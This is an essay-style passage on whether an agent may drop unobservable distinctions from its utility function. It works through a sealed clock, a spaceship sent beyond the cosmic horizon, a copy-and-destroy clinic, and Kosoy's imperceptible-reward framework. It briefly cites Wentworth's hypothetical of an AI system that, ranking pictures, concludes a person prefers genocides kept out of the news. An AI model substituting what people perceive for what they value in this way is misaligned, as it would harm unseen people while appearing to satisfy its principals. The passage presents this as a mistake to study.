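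Arbital's default rule is that if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y replaces X in the utility function. If heat is the motion of particles, an agent that valued heat should value that motion. The rule gives less guidance when one old category turns out to cover several things. A diamond maker that discovers neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14, which bonds like ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons, counts as carbon. This is a question about values that didn't arise under the original utility function. Arbital recommends that an AI system ask its programmers about such ambiguities, especially if the possible answers call for different plans, and advises against optimising for a weighted mixture of the answers, such as de Blanc's average.

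### Letting the utility function decide what to merge

The agent could instead consult its utility function before merging anything. Brodu does this with decisional states, which group all pasts that have the same best predictions and the same highest expected utility. In his utility function U(y, z), y is the prediction someone acts on, and z is what actually happens.

One of his examples is deciding whether to set up equipment outdoors. Predicting sun means putting the equipment out, which has utility 1 if the day is sunny and −2 if rain damages it. Predicting rain means keeping it inside, which has utility −1 if the day is sunny, because of the missed opportunity, and 0 if it rains. If the chance of sun is s, putting the equipment out has expected utility 3s − 2 and keeping it inside has −s, so putting it out is better when s is above 1/2.

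Mornings with s = 0.2 and s = 0.6 have the same highest expected utility, −0.2, but the best decision differs, so they belong to different decisional states. Now suppose two mornings both have an 80% chance of sun, but the other 20% is drizzle on one and a storm on the other. If drizzle and storms do the same damage, the mornings belong to the same decisional state even though their forecasts differ. If putting the equipment out in a storm has utility −10 instead of −2, then on the morning with a possible storm, putting it out has expected utility −1.2 and keeping it inside has −0.8, so the two mornings belong to different decisional states.

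However, decisional states as they stand don't help with the clock. Brodu first groups pasts that give the same predictions, then merges some of those groups to form decisional states. He regards the original groups as the finest scale at which a utility function can meaningfully apply. If the predictions cover only what the agent will observe, a running clock and a stopped one are in the same group from the start. To separate them, the agent has to predict the clock's condition as well, even though it will never be able to check it.

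Bisimulation merges two states only if they match under every action. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) sets out the classic version, which also requires the states' immediate rewards to match. If the reward at each step includes 10 for a running clock, this version keeps the running and stopped states separate, although the agent can neither affect nor observe the difference.

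But "every action" covers only the actions the agent has now. Suppose the agent knows that the clock has stopped, but not whether it is intact or broken. Both conditions are worth 0, and none of the agent's current actions can change either one, so the test allows the agent to merge them. The magnet can start only an intact clock, so it is worth 8 if the clock has an 80% chance of being intact and 2 if the chance is 20%. An agent that has merged the two conditions cannot tell which price is reasonable. Merging states based on rewards preserves differences in what they are worth now, but can lose differences in what they could become. The agent therefore still needs to store the detailed model and repeat the merger whenever it gains an action.

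### Concepts that survive a change of model

Whether a stored utility function remains usable depends on whether its concepts still exist in the new model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove that they must under a certain condition. A latent is a quantity that a model infers instead of observing directly, such as the temperature of a gas. Wentworth and Lorell consider two models that make the same predictions about a pair of observable things but may use different latents. They ask when a latent in one model is guaranteed to be a function of the latents in the other, so that it can be calculated from them.

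Wentworth and Lorell answer with two conditions, and they call a latent that meets both a natural latent. The first, mediation, requires the two observables to be independent once the latent is known. The second, redundancy, requires either observable alone to be enough to determine the latent. Temperature approximately meets both conditions for two well-separated portions of a gas in equilibrium. Measuring either portion gives the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one portion reveal almost nothing about the other.

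They assume that the other model's latents also satisfy mediation, so those latents must carry any information that the two observables share. Redundancy means that the observables share all the information in a natural latent, so the other model's latents must determine it. Conversely, the other model could use either observable as its latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. A latent that is a function of whatever the other model uses must therefore be a function of each observable alone, so it satisfies redundancy.

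The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. Unless the coin is very nearly fair, both batches have the same majority. If every bias is equally likely at first, knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, where 1 bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin flip. The theorem then implies that the coin's bias determines the first batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

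Some pairs of observables have no natural latent, and where one exists it may be coarser than what the agent values. A comment on Wentworth and Lorell's post *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a temperature that determines both whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. If both happen at about the same temperature, either sign shows which side of that threshold the temperature is on, but not the exact temperature. The guarantee then covers only the side of the threshold, so an agent that cares about the exact temperature might find nothing in its new model that corresponds to it. The post's theorem is that if a latent approximately meets a looser version of the conditions, as the exact temperature does here, then some latent approximately meets the strict version. The original proof contained an invalid step,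 but a new proof followed in August 2026.

The clock in the box has no such guarantee, because no observation reveals whether it is running. A new model may therefore leave out the clock's condition and still predict as accurately as one that includes it.

Another of Wentworth and Lorell's examples doesn't solve this problem on its own. In that example, part of a system's state almost never changes while everything else gets thoroughly mixed, so that part is approximately a natural latent between the state now and the state much later. The clock's condition never changes either, but the two observables in the example are complete states of the system. To apply the example to the clock, the old and new models would already have to agree on a description of the world that included the inside of the box.

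## A spaceship sent beyond the reach of any signal

The agent could not affect the clock in the sealed box until a new action became available. An agent can also lose its influence over something it could once affect. *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes a case in which the agent also never learns the result. The people of Earth can launch a spaceship at nearly the speed of light towards a distant supercluster, a vast group of galaxies. By the time the passengers arrive and found a colony, the expansion of the universe will prevent their messages from ever reaching Earth. Yudkowsky asks whether the launch would still be worth the effort, for the sake of the people who would live happily there.

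Before the launch, people on Earth can affect whether the colony will exist, but they can't observe it. The cancellation argument applies only to distinctions that no action can affect, so it gives no reason to drop the colony's existence from a utility function. A rule that dropped everything unobservable would remove it.

### How far a message can travel

Because the universe is expanding, light on its way to a distant galaxy has to cross a gap that widens during the journey. If the expansion keeps accelerating, there are galaxies that the light will never reach, however long it travels. The limit for light that sets out now is

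distance = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the scale of cosmic distances at time t relative to today. Dividing by a(t) converts each stretch of the journey into today's distances. Under the standard model of cosmology, a(t) grows so fast that the total is finite.

Cosmologists call this limit the event horizon. Re Fiorentin and Re Fiorentin (2025), in *Cosmological horizons*, calculate that it is 16.59 ± 0.18 billion light years away. Light that leaves Earth today will never reach a galaxy that is now beyond that distance, and light that leaves such a galaxy today will never reach Earth. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the region inside the horizon the affectable universe and estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies.

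The voyage and the message home must together fit within this limit. Suppose the ship travels at almost the speed of light to a galaxy now 10 billion light years away. The voyage uses up 10 of the 16.6 billion light years, leaving 6.6 billion for a message that needs 10 billion. As Ord points out, nothing can report back from beyond half the distance to the horizon, or about 8.3 billion light years. Yudkowsky's ship must therefore be heading for somewhere between 8.3 and 16.6 billion light years away. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, that shell makes up seven-eighths of the affectable universe, so people on Earth could never hear from most of the places a fast enough ship could reach.

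These distances assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density, but recent observations cast some doubt on this. Peña, writing for the University of California, reports that data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, combined with other measurements, favour a changing dark energy at 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the combination, which is below the 5 sigma physicists require for a discovery. *Beyond $j=1$* (2026) similarly describes the standard model as disfavoured at roughly 3 to 4 sigma.

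The horizon can remain even if dark energy changes over time, because the number of reachable galaxies can stay finite as long as the expansion keeps accelerating. But *Relaxation Dark Energy* (2026) proposes a model in which the acceleration ends and there is no event horizon. If that model is right, the colonists' message could eventually get home, and the example would need another reason for their silence, though the decision problem would stay the same.

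### Implied and additional invisibles

An agent that values the colony also needs some reason to think the colony will exist. Yudkowsky considers a single photon sent into the empty space between superclusters. If the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, eventually nobody on Earth will be able to interact with the photon, even in principle. Yudkowsky argues that it would be silly to think the photon then disappears. Its disappearance would violate conservation of energy, and physics would need an extra law to make photons vanish once out of reach.

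Yudkowsky argues that a theory's simplicity depends on its laws, not on how many objects it describes. In two formal versions of Occam's razor, Solomonoff induction and minimum message length, a theory's complexity depends on how much code or text is needed to state it. A theory that already describes how stars behave needs no more equations to cover another billion of them. Adding a law about vanishing photons makes the theory longer, and each extra bit halves its prior probability, the probability it has before any evidence. An extra law that took 10 bits to state would make the theory's prior probability about 1,000 times lower.

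A commenter on Yudkowsky's post objects that simulating a region of space requires the positions of its particles as well as the laws of physics. In the post, Yudkowsky accepts part of this point, since he counts extra particles against a theory if its predictions depend on exactly where they are. But the objection doesn't favour the theory that the photon vanishes, because a description of the world already had to include the photon when it left Earth, and removing it later doesn't make the description any shorter.

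Yudkowsky calls the photon an implied invisible because its continued existence follows from physical laws that have passed many tests. An additional invisible is something that no tested law implies, such as a monster that eats the photon. A collision with a speck of dust would also count if there were no evidence for the dust. Yudkowsky recommends leaving additional invisibles at their prior probability and not keeping track of them.

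The same distinction applies to the ship. If half of all similar ships arrive on shorter voyages, engineers have some evidence that this one also has a 0.5 chance of arriving safely. Nothing in physics suggests that ships become less reliable because their signals can no longer get home. A belief that friendly aliens have already built a city for the colonists would be an additional invisible, so it should not make anyone more willing to launch.

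Yudkowsky writes that he can't think of a case where the principle fails in practice, but he admits exotic exceptions in theory. Suppose invisible demons will torture an enormous number of people, somewhere nobody can check, if anyone ever says the word "Niblick". There is no evidence for the demons, so their prior probability is tiny, but the stakes can be large enough to outweigh that. If the story has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and involves 10⁴⁰ victims, far fewer than in Yudkowsky's version, the expected number of victims from saying the word is about 8 billion. A small probability alone therefore does not justify dropping a distinction.

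### Beliefs that predict nothing

Some readers rejected even implied invisibles. One wrote that someone who thinks the universe ends where interaction becomes impossible will expect the same experiences as Yudkowsky, so there is nothing to argue about. Another held that existence is a relation between things, so a photon that can no longer interact with Yudkowsky has ceased to exist relative to him.

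*This Territory Does Not Exist* (2020) develops this criticism most fully. It defends verificationism, the view that a claim about what exists is meaningless unless it affects what someone expects to experience. The essay treats the photon as part of a model for making predictions, and holds that asking whether the photon "really exists" adds nothing to the model. It does not claim that the photon disappears.

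Yudkowsky added the spaceship to his post to show why the question can matter. Someone who thinks the passengers will live happily may have a very good reason to pay for the ship, while someone who thinks it will stop existing on the way has none. They expect the same observations for the rest of their lives but make different decisions.

*This Territory Does Not Exist* calls this a tough question and answers that helping people nearby raises the same difficulty, because it also considers the claim that other people have inner experiences meaningless. The author expects both ordinary altruism and the decision about the spaceship to survive this problem somehow. In the discussion below the essay, however, the author says that decisions should not depend on claims that are irrelevant to predictions.

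The two answers seem to conflict. If the passengers' welfare is as good a reason to act as a neighbour's, then the decision to launch depends on something that makes no difference to what anyone on Earth will observe. If decisions must never depend on such things, there is no reason to launch. Helping a neighbour would still have visible results, such as a smile or a word of thanks, but helping the colony would have none. Another reader of Yudkowsky's post imagines a case closer to home, in which a machine tortures someone in a sealed box for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence. That reader still counts the torture as bad, though no one outside will ever observe it.

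A reader of *This Territory Does Not Exist* replies more directly that altruism is a value, not a belief. A utility function doesn't have to improve anyone's predictions, and it can rank two outcomes differently even if they look the same from Earth. The evidence that the colony will exist comes from tested laws and the record of earlier ships, not from wanting it to exist. The utility function specifies only how much the colony matters.

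In *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky also responds to the objection that claims about the ship are meaningless. He suggests that a claim can be true or false if the speaker can locate its subject by following causes and effects in either direction. Someone on Earth who has seen the shipyard can locate the ship as something the shipyard built, even if the ship never affects anyone on Earth again. On this account, "the ship still exists" is meaningful and probably true, though nobody on Earth can test it.

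### Three people decide whether to launch

Ann, Ben and Cara must each decide whether to launch a spaceship that will travel beyond the reach of any signal. Suppose a launch reduces utility by 10 units and has a 0.5 chance of producing a colony worth 1,000. They agree about the physics, the odds and the value of the colonists' lives, and differ only in which distinctions they drop from their utility functions.

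Ann keeps the colony in her utility function. For her, launching has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 − 10 = 490, and staying put has 0, so she launches.

Ben drops from his utility function whatever he will never observe. He will notice the cost but not the colony, so launching is worth −10 to him and he doesn't launch. He decides this even if he is quite sure that the colony would exist, because his utility function leaves it out.

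Ben's rule also makes a colony's value depend oddly on its distance. If Ben could live forever, he would count a colony 8.2 billion light years away but not an identical one 8.4 billion light years away, because only the nearer colony's message would ever reach him. If he has only 50 years left to live, he should ignore even a colony 30 light years away, since the ship's journey and the message back would together take at least 60 years. Ben could avoid this by counting the colony at its expected value given what he knows, as Kosoy suggests for rewards that an agent cannot perceive. Launching would then be worth 490 to him as well.

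Cara drops only distinctions that none of her remaining options can affect. Before the launch, the probability of a colony is 0.5 if she launches and 0 if she doesn't, so she keeps the colony in her utility function, gets the same 490 as Ann, and launches.

### Open before launch, closed afterwards

A comment on Yudkowsky's post describes the situation using light cones. An event's future light cone contains every place and time that a signal from the event could reach. The colony is in the future light cone of the decision to launch, but the person who made that decision is never in the colony's future light cone. That person can therefore affect the colony but never observe it.

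Once the ship has left, Cara may no longer have any option that changes the probability of a colony. The colony's 500 units of expected utility are then the same whatever she does next, so she can drop them without changing how she ranks her options. If she had dropped them the day before the launch, she would not have sent the ship. Whether a distinction can be affected therefore depends on the time and on the options that remain.

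An agent can sometimes affect a ship after launching it. Suppose the ship travels at 99% of the speed of light towards a galaxy that is now 10 billion light years away. A radio signal travels slightly faster than the ship, so a warning sent up to 100 million years after the launch would reach the ship before it arrived. The passengers could act on the warning even though no reply could ever get back. If Cara can send such a warning, she should keep the colony in her utility function. To make the launch her last chance to affect the colony, suppose that the ship has no receiver and that she cannot catch up with it.

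An agent can also lose influence just by waiting. Light that leaves later can reach fewer galaxies, and Ord estimates that about three pass out of reach each year. A galaxy now 16 billion light years away will be out of reach in roughly 600 million years. Waiting a billion years would put about 20% of the affectable galaxies out of reach, and waiting 10 billion years about 80%. After about 150 billion years, only the galaxies gravitationally bound to our own would remain within reach.

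One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed a rule for beliefs that resembles Cara's rule for utilities. The reader ignores any model of reality in which all actions are equally good, because such a model gives no reason to choose among them. This rule does not justify ignoring the colony before the launch, because launching is better if the ship will survive and keeping the 10 units is better if it will vanish on the way. The choice between these two models stops mattering only after the launch, when nothing Cara can do depends on the ship's fate.

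### A second ship

Cara's rule worked for the first launch, but a second ship can make it fail. Suppose Ann and Cara have each launched a ship, and that any failure happens too far out for a distress call to get home. Each can now send a second ship to the same planet. It costs 300 and has a 0.5 chance of success, whatever happened to the first. The planet has room for only one colony, so a successful second ship adds 1,000 if the first failed and nothing otherwise.

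Ann remembers the first ship. The second is useful only if the first failed and the second succeeds, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It is worth 250 to her, less than its cost of 300, so she doesn't send it.

Cara dropped the first ship from her utility function once she could no longer affect it. The function now depends only on whether the second ship founds a colony, so that ship is worth 0.5 × 1,000 = 500 to her and she sends it. This is a mistake by the utility function that she and Ann started with. Two ships have a 0.75 chance of producing a colony and cost 310, for an expected utility of 440, while Ann's single ship has an expected utility of 490.

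Cara applied her rule correctly, since the second ship can't change whether the first one arrived. But the cancellation argument also requires the utility to be a sum, and here it isn't, because the value of the second ship's arrival depends on what happened to the first. If the ships were going to different planets and each colony were worth 1,000 regardless of the other, the second ship would be worth 500 to Ann too, and Cara could forget the first ship without any loss.

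The outcome also depends on how Cara describes what she values. If she values the planet having a colony, regardless of which ship founded it, the second ship can affect whether it has one, so under her rule she keeps that distinction. As with the magnet and the clock, this helps only if she knew in advance that she might be able to send a second ship. Otherwise she would already have dropped the distinction, and would need a stored copy of her original utility function to recover it.

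Another remedy is to average over the first ship's fate instead of ignoring it. If the second ship arrives, the planet has a colony, which is worth 1,000. If it doesn't arrive, there is a 0.5 chance that the first ship did, which is worth 500. The second ship's arrival therefore adds only 500, and a 0.5 chance of adding 500 is worth 250. With these averages, Cara makes the same choice as Ann.

The averages are correct only while the odds stay the same. Suppose engineers on Earth, without any signal from the first ship, later find a flaw in its engine, raising the probability that it failed from 0.5 to 0.9. The second ship has a different engine, so its odds don't change. The second launch is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 450, and Ann sends the ship for an expected gain of 150. If Cara kept only the averages, she still values the launch at 250 and doesn't send it. To use the news, she needs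 a world model that still includes the first ship and a utility function that still depends on whether it arrived.

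## Destroying the original after making a perfect copy

Nobody on Earth could learn what became of the colony because it was too far away, but a fact about a person sitting across the table can be just as impossible to learn. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a traveller who goes to Mars by machine. A scanner on Earth records the exact state of every cell and destroys the body. A radio signal carries the record to Mars in three minutes, and a replicator there builds an exact copy of the body out of new matter. The person who wakes up on Mars remembers the traveller's life and still has the cut from that morning's shave.

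Parfit reports in *The unimportance of identity* that people who think about such cases disagree. Some see the machine as a fast way to travel, while others believe that the traveller dies and a mere replica wakes up. An agent that takes the second view may place a high value on keeping the original body alive. Whether it is right to do so is a question about ethics and personal identity. It is a separate question, with a much more definite answer, whether the agent can still act on that value if it drops the distinction between original and copy.

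### Merging the two outcomes

On Mars, the surroundings would show which body had survived. To remove that clue, suppose a clinic on Earth makes a perfect copy of a visitor, Dana, and keeps the copy unconscious. Dana decides in advance which body will go home, and the clinic destroys the other body and all of its own records. If she keeps the original, she first has to spend an uncomfortable hour in the scanner. Whichever body she chooses leaves at noon by the same door and remembers nothing after the copying began.

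Dana assigns a utility of 100 to the survival of her original body and −1 to the hour in the scanner. She places no value on the copy. Keeping the original is then worth 99, and replacing it is worth 0.

The end states "original at home" and "copy at home" are predictively equivalent, because every answer to a question, medical test result and later event has the same probability in both. If Dana merges them, her world model has a single end state, "Dana at home", with some utility u. Keeping the original is then worth u − 1 and replacing it is worth u, so she replaces it, whether u is 0, 100 or the 50 that de Blanc's translation method would give. By her original utility function, she has given up 100 to save 1, a net loss of 99.

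The cancellation argument doesn't support this merger. Dana's choice moves the probability that her original body survives from 0 to 1, so it affects the distinction even though the distinction is unobservable. The merger also has the strange result that the discomfort of the hour in the scanner still counts against keeping the original, while the destruction of her body no longer counts at all. The discomfort counts because Dana perceives it while it lasts, although she will not remember it.

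Parfit would not share Dana's preference, because he argues that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival. Someone he persuades might lower the 100 to 0 and would then be right, by their own values, to skip the hour in the scanner. Dana makes the same choice without hearing any argument about survival, only because two states give the same predictions.

A real clinic could only come close to the stipulated case, because it could not remove every trace. Aaronson points out in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* that after people have burned the books and silenced the witnesses, the air, the soil and the light escaping into space still hold a record of what happened. Erasing that record completely would mean running the region's physical history backwards. Dana's case requires somewhat less, since she can never catch up with light that has already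 left, but the traces in the air and soil are harder to discount.

### Values that depend on hidden facts

Dana's unusual preference depends on something hidden, as many ordinary values do. Wentworth (2020) argues in *The Pointers Problem* that human values are mostly about latent variables, which people infer from what they see and hear. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and may never find out. People also care about the happiness of strangers they will never meet. In both cases, they care about whether the other person is actually happy, not about their own estimate of it.

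Wentworth shows what can go wrong when an AI system confuses what someone values with what they perceive. The system shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. Some of these worlds contain a genocide in a remote country, but most of their pictures don't show it. The person marks down only the worlds whose pictures include mass graves, probably in news reports, so the system concludes that the person prefers genocides that stay out of the news. The killings in this example are observable, but the person doesn't notice them. Dropping distinctions that are unobservable in principle is a less extreme version of the same mistake, because it also replaces what someone values with what they could perceive.

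Under the cancellation argument, an agent can leave the happiness of distant strangers out of its calculations and, as Wentworth points out, still value that happiness. But Dana can't leave out the fate of her body, because it depends on her choice.

A more serious difficulty is that a latent variable may not correspond to anything real. A person might value the happiness of ghosts, and Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for that person if ghosts don't exist. If "the original" were like "the ghost", Dana would have assigned the 100 to something that doesn't exist.

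Parfit describes a view on which the word does refer to something. Two white billiard balls can be exactly alike and still be two balls. If someone paints one red, it is still the same ball. On the standard view of physical objects, this is because a continuous path through space and time connects the white ball to the red one, and the ball's existence at each point on the path is partly caused by its existence at the point before. Dana's original body is the one that such a path connects to the body that walked into the clinic. Someone who uses the word to mean the continued existence of a soul may have a harder problem, since there may be no souls.

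If being the original depends on an object's history, then a world where the original survives and a world where only the copy survives can have the same arrangement of matter at a given time and differ only in how it came about. A utility function that depends only on the present arrangement of matter must assign both worlds the same utility. To distinguish them, it must depend on either the history of the world or a model in which each state includes a label, "original" or "copy", that records the relevant history.

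### Suffering in a sealed box

The surviving body remains either the original or a copy for as long as it exists, but suffering can begin and end without leaving a trace. A reader of Yudkowsky's post, for example, imagined torture in a sealed box. If the torture has a utility of −100, and the operator gains 1 from running the machine that carries it out and then destroys the evidence, running the machine is worth −99 and leaving it off is worth 0.

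Nothing gets out of the box, so states that differ only in what is happening inside are predictively equivalent, even while the machine is running. If the operator merges these states, the calculation includes the payment but not the torture, so the operator runs the machine.

Destroying the original in the sealed box goes further than erasing a memory, because no one is left who knows what happened. Moller paraphrases a case of Parfit's in which a hospital carries out an extremely painful operation without anaesthetic, then gives the patient drugs that erase the memory of it. The patient wakes up unsure whether the operation has taken place and asks the nurse. A hospital that judged operations only by what patients remembered would ignore the pain, but one that dropped only unobservable distinctions would still count it, because the nurse knows about the operation.

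Encryption could hide suffering without any walls. Aaronson describes a puzzle by his former student Andy Drucker that uses fully homomorphic encryption, a way to compute with encrypted data without decrypting it. Someone simulates a brain under this encryption and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer seems to be turning one string of random symbols into another. Drucker's question is whether the simulated brain is conscious.

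jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that if a simulated mind can be conscious at all, an encrypted one can too, even after someone destroys the key. With the key next to the computer, encryption is only one more layer of software, and decrypting the output gives whatever the unencrypted mind would have produced. Moving the key a centimetre away should make no difference. Many such moves can take it a light year away, and it would be odd if destroying it at that distance affected the mind. Someone might also guess the key later. If the mind had depended on the key, its consciousness would have stopped and then started again while the computation ran on unchanged.

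An observer with enough computing power could find the encrypted mind's key by trial and error. But the example shows that an observer could know a machine's complete physical state and still be unable, in practice, to tell whether it contained suffering.

Aaronson explores a view that would give a different answer, though he says he isn't convinced. On this view, a system is conscious only if it keeps turning microscopic fluctuations into lasting records that nobody can reverse. A simulation that its operator could run exactly backwards would not be conscious, so torturing it would harm nobody. When members of his audience asked whether erasing every physical record of an atrocity would mean it had never happened, he was willing to accept that it would. Melting down the box would not be enough, because the heat and light would still carry traces.

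An operator who is unsure whether someone really suffers can keep the distinction and weigh the suffering by its probability, p. Running the machine then has an expected utility of 1 − 100p, so the operator should refuse whenever p is above 0.01. Merging the states has the same effect as setting p to 0, but predictive equivalence gives no reason to think that p is 0.

### A reward that no observation can reveal

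The best argument for excluding such distinctions is the learning argument in Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. It is based on the earlier example of an agent that can never find out which action earns a reward.

The example is a partially observable Markov decision process, a decision process in which the agent receives observations but does not see the state directly. There are three states. The initial state s₀ has reward 1/2, s₋ has reward 0 and s₊ has reward 1. The agent has two actions, a₋ and a₊, and always receives the same observation. It knows the rewards of the states but not which of two transition rules is true. The result of each action is the same from every state:

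| | Action a₋ | Action a₊ |
|---|---|---|
| **Rule T₋** | leads to s₊, reward 1 | leads to s₋, reward 0 |
| **Rule T₊** | leads to s₋, reward 0 | leads to s₊, reward 1 |

No mistake is permanent, since the agent can reach the good state from the bad one in a single step. But it should always choose a₊ under T₊ and a₋ under T₋, and it can never learn from observation which rule is true.

Kosoy measures the problem by Bayesian regret, which is the regret averaged over the rules that the agent thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. If the rules are equally likely and the discount factor γ is 0.9, the learner expects to earn 1/2 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. A reference agent that knows the true rule earns 1/2 at the first step and 1 at every later step, for a discounted total of 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5, so the regret is 4.5. As γ approaches 1 and the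 distant future counts for more, the average regret per step approaches 1/2, whereas it would shrink towards zero in a problem that an agent can learn.

The earlier remedy of replacing a hidden reward with its expected value lowers the regret without helping the agent. With equal credence in the two rules, the expected reward is 1/2 whatever happens, so the learner and the reference agent both total 5 and the regret is 0. Kosoy explains that the reference agent now behaves as if it knew what it would observe but not which state it was in. The learner still earns 4.5 less than it could have if it had known the true rule.

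Kosoy attributes the problem to s₋ and s₊ having different rewards but no observable difference. Caring about them is like caring about the condition of a Flying Spaghetti Monster in a world that behaves the same whether or not the monster exists. Kosoy therefore attaches rewards to states defined by their observable consequences rather than to labels in a model.

### What an experiment could measure

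Kosoy calls these instrumental states. The simplest ones cover a single step. For example, if a machine has two levers and a light that may flash when someone pulls one, its one-step state is a pair of numbers, the probabilities of a flash after pulling the first lever and after pulling the second. The possible states therefore form a square. A two-step state also includes the new pair of probabilities after each combination of lever and result. Extending this to infinitely many steps gives a complete description of how the machine would respond to any policy. Predictively equivalent environments correspond to the same instrumental state.

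The earlier example has only one possible observation, so s₀, s₋ and s₊ are all the same instrumental state and must have the same reward. "Original at home" and "copy at home" must also have the same reward as each other. The definition therefore requires the merger that made Dana lose 99.

A reward function on instrumental states must be continuous and affine. Continuous means that if two environments behave alike for the first n steps, the difference between their rewards shrinks to zero as n grows. Affine means that the reward of a mixture is the probability-weighted average of the rewards of its components.

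The product of the two flash probabilities shows why the second condition matters. Suppose a machine is equally likely to flash for both levers or for neither. The product is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is 0.5. Someone who can pull only one lever can't distinguish this machine from one that flashes half the time for either lever, where the product is 0.25. A reward equal to the product would therefore depend on a difference that no one could detect with a single pull. The average of the two probabilities is 0.5 for both machines, so a reward equal to the average is allowed.

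Kosoy proves that a reward meets these conditions exactly when some experiment can estimate it. An experiment is a policy that is certain to stop eventually, together with a rule that scores the record of what happened. If the possible scores are bounded, an experiment's expected score is a continuous and affine function of the initial state. Conversely, for every continuous and affine reward between 0 and 1, there is an experiment whose expected score always equals the reward of its initial state.

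To estimate the average of the two flash probabilities, the experimenter can toss a coin to choose a lever, pull it, and score 1 for a flash and 0 otherwise. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, the expected score is their average, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The proof extends this idea by starting from a rough estimate that depends on only a few steps and adding a series of corrections that depend on more and more steps. The experimenter picks one part of the series at random, tests only that part, and scales up the result to account for the untested parts.

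The theorem guarantees only that the estimate is right on average. A single pull scores 0 or 1, even when the average is 0.6. The experiment may also ruin what it measures. Kosoy imagines an agent that wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box and shapes scrap metal by pulling levers on the outside. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but this also makes the machinery thrash about and spoil the shapes, so the agent has to leave its paperclips unseen most of the time. Instrumental rewards allow for this because they require only that an experiment could reveal the paperclips, not that the agent runs it.

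One advantage of restricting rewards in this way is that they still apply after a change of world model, without a translation like de Blanc's, because every model that makes predictions assigns an instrumental state to each of its own states. The restriction also makes learning possible in many cases. For example, a robot that sorts gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold but does not know whether gold is the heavier metal until it weighs one.

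Kosoy proves a bound on average regret for problems of this type that shrinks roughly as the cube root of (1 − γ) ln(1/(1 − γ)). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.9999 cuts the bound to a little over a quarter. The proof assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes and that the experiments' expected length is bounded. None of this holds for Dana's 100. A new world model might have no label for the original body, and if she was wrong about how the clinic worked, nothing would correct her.

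### An unlearnable reward can still favour one act

The example shows that an agent may be unable to improve its choices through experience, but some choices can still be better than others. With a credence of 0.7 in rule T₊, action a₊ has an expected reward of 0.7 and a₋ has 0.3. At γ = 0.9, always choosing a₊ has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.8, and always choosing a₋ has 3.2. An agent that always chooses a₊ still has a regret of 2.7, which no amount of experience will reduce, but it expects 3.6 more than one that always chooses a₋.

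Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value, as Kosoy allows, preserves this preference. An agent that merged s₋ and s₊ would see no difference between the actions, so it would choose a₋ if a₊ carried an extra penalty of even 0.01.

The clinic might have the same problem. Dana can press a green button or a red one. One keeps the original and the other replaces it, and her credence that green keeps it is 0.7. Leaving aside the hour in the scanner, pressing green is worth 70 and pressing red is worth 30. She could return every year for a new copy and never find out whether she was right. She should still press green, and should be willing to give up as much as 40 to press it instead of red.

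In the bare example, the two rules mirror each other and nothing favours either, so 0.5 seems the natural credence in each. The good state then has probability 0.5 whichever action the agent takes, so the distinction is unaffectable according to the agent's own credences. The agent can therefore drop the reward without ever choosing differently. The same is true of the Flying Spaghetti Monster if there is no reason to think that any action is likelier to please it than to offend it.

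Dana is in a better position. Before the copying starts, she can read the clinic's wiring diagram and test the same type of switch on other equipment. Her belief about what green does is then what Yudkowsky calls an implied invisible, supported by things people have checked. Kosoy's argument is a good reason not to give a learning agent a reward that none of its observations can bear on, but a much weaker reason for Dana to discard a value she already has and can act on with better than even odds.

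### Rewards that depend on the agent's own acts

In Kosoy's framework, a reward can also depend on the history, which is the list of everything the agent has done and observed. A reward that depends on both the history and the current instrumental state is called semi-instrumental. This restores the distinction that Dana lost, because "Dana chose to keep the original" and "Dana chose to replace it" are different histories even if everything after noon is the same, so they can have utilities of 100 and 0.

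Kosoy notes that an agent can estimate such a reward only while it remembers the history, and may never be able to again once it forgets. The person who goes home from the clinic has forgotten the history and cannot say whether it was worth 100 or 0. This doesn't affect the decision, because Dana makes it before she forgets.

A more general problem is that any policy, however foolish, is optimal for some semi-instrumental reward. For example, a reward can give the agent 1 whenever it does what the policy prescribes for the history so far, and 0 otherwise. If the policy is to spin on the spot forever, a robot that does so is optimal for that reward. Kosoy concludes that, without further assumptions, these rewards cannot be used to distinguish intelligent from unintelligent behaviour. Instrumental rewards depend only on the state of the environment, so being optimal for one of them seems to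 be a stronger condition.

This is a serious objection to using the whole class of rewards to explain what an agent is trying to do, because an observer who may choose any reward on histories can explain any behavior and therefore can't predict any. It is less of an objection to a single reward specified in advance. If an observer already knows that Dana prefers her original body, they can make definite predictions about which machines she will use and how much she will pay.

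But a reward attached directly to her act would get some of those predictions wrong. Suppose a technician offers to rewire the green button for 20 so that it is certain to keep the original. Dana values survival, so she should accept, since 100 − 20 = 80 is better than the 70 she gets from pressing green as it is. If her utility function instead gave 100 to every history in which she pressed green, she would refuse, because she would value pressing the button rather than the survival of her body and would get the 100 without paying.

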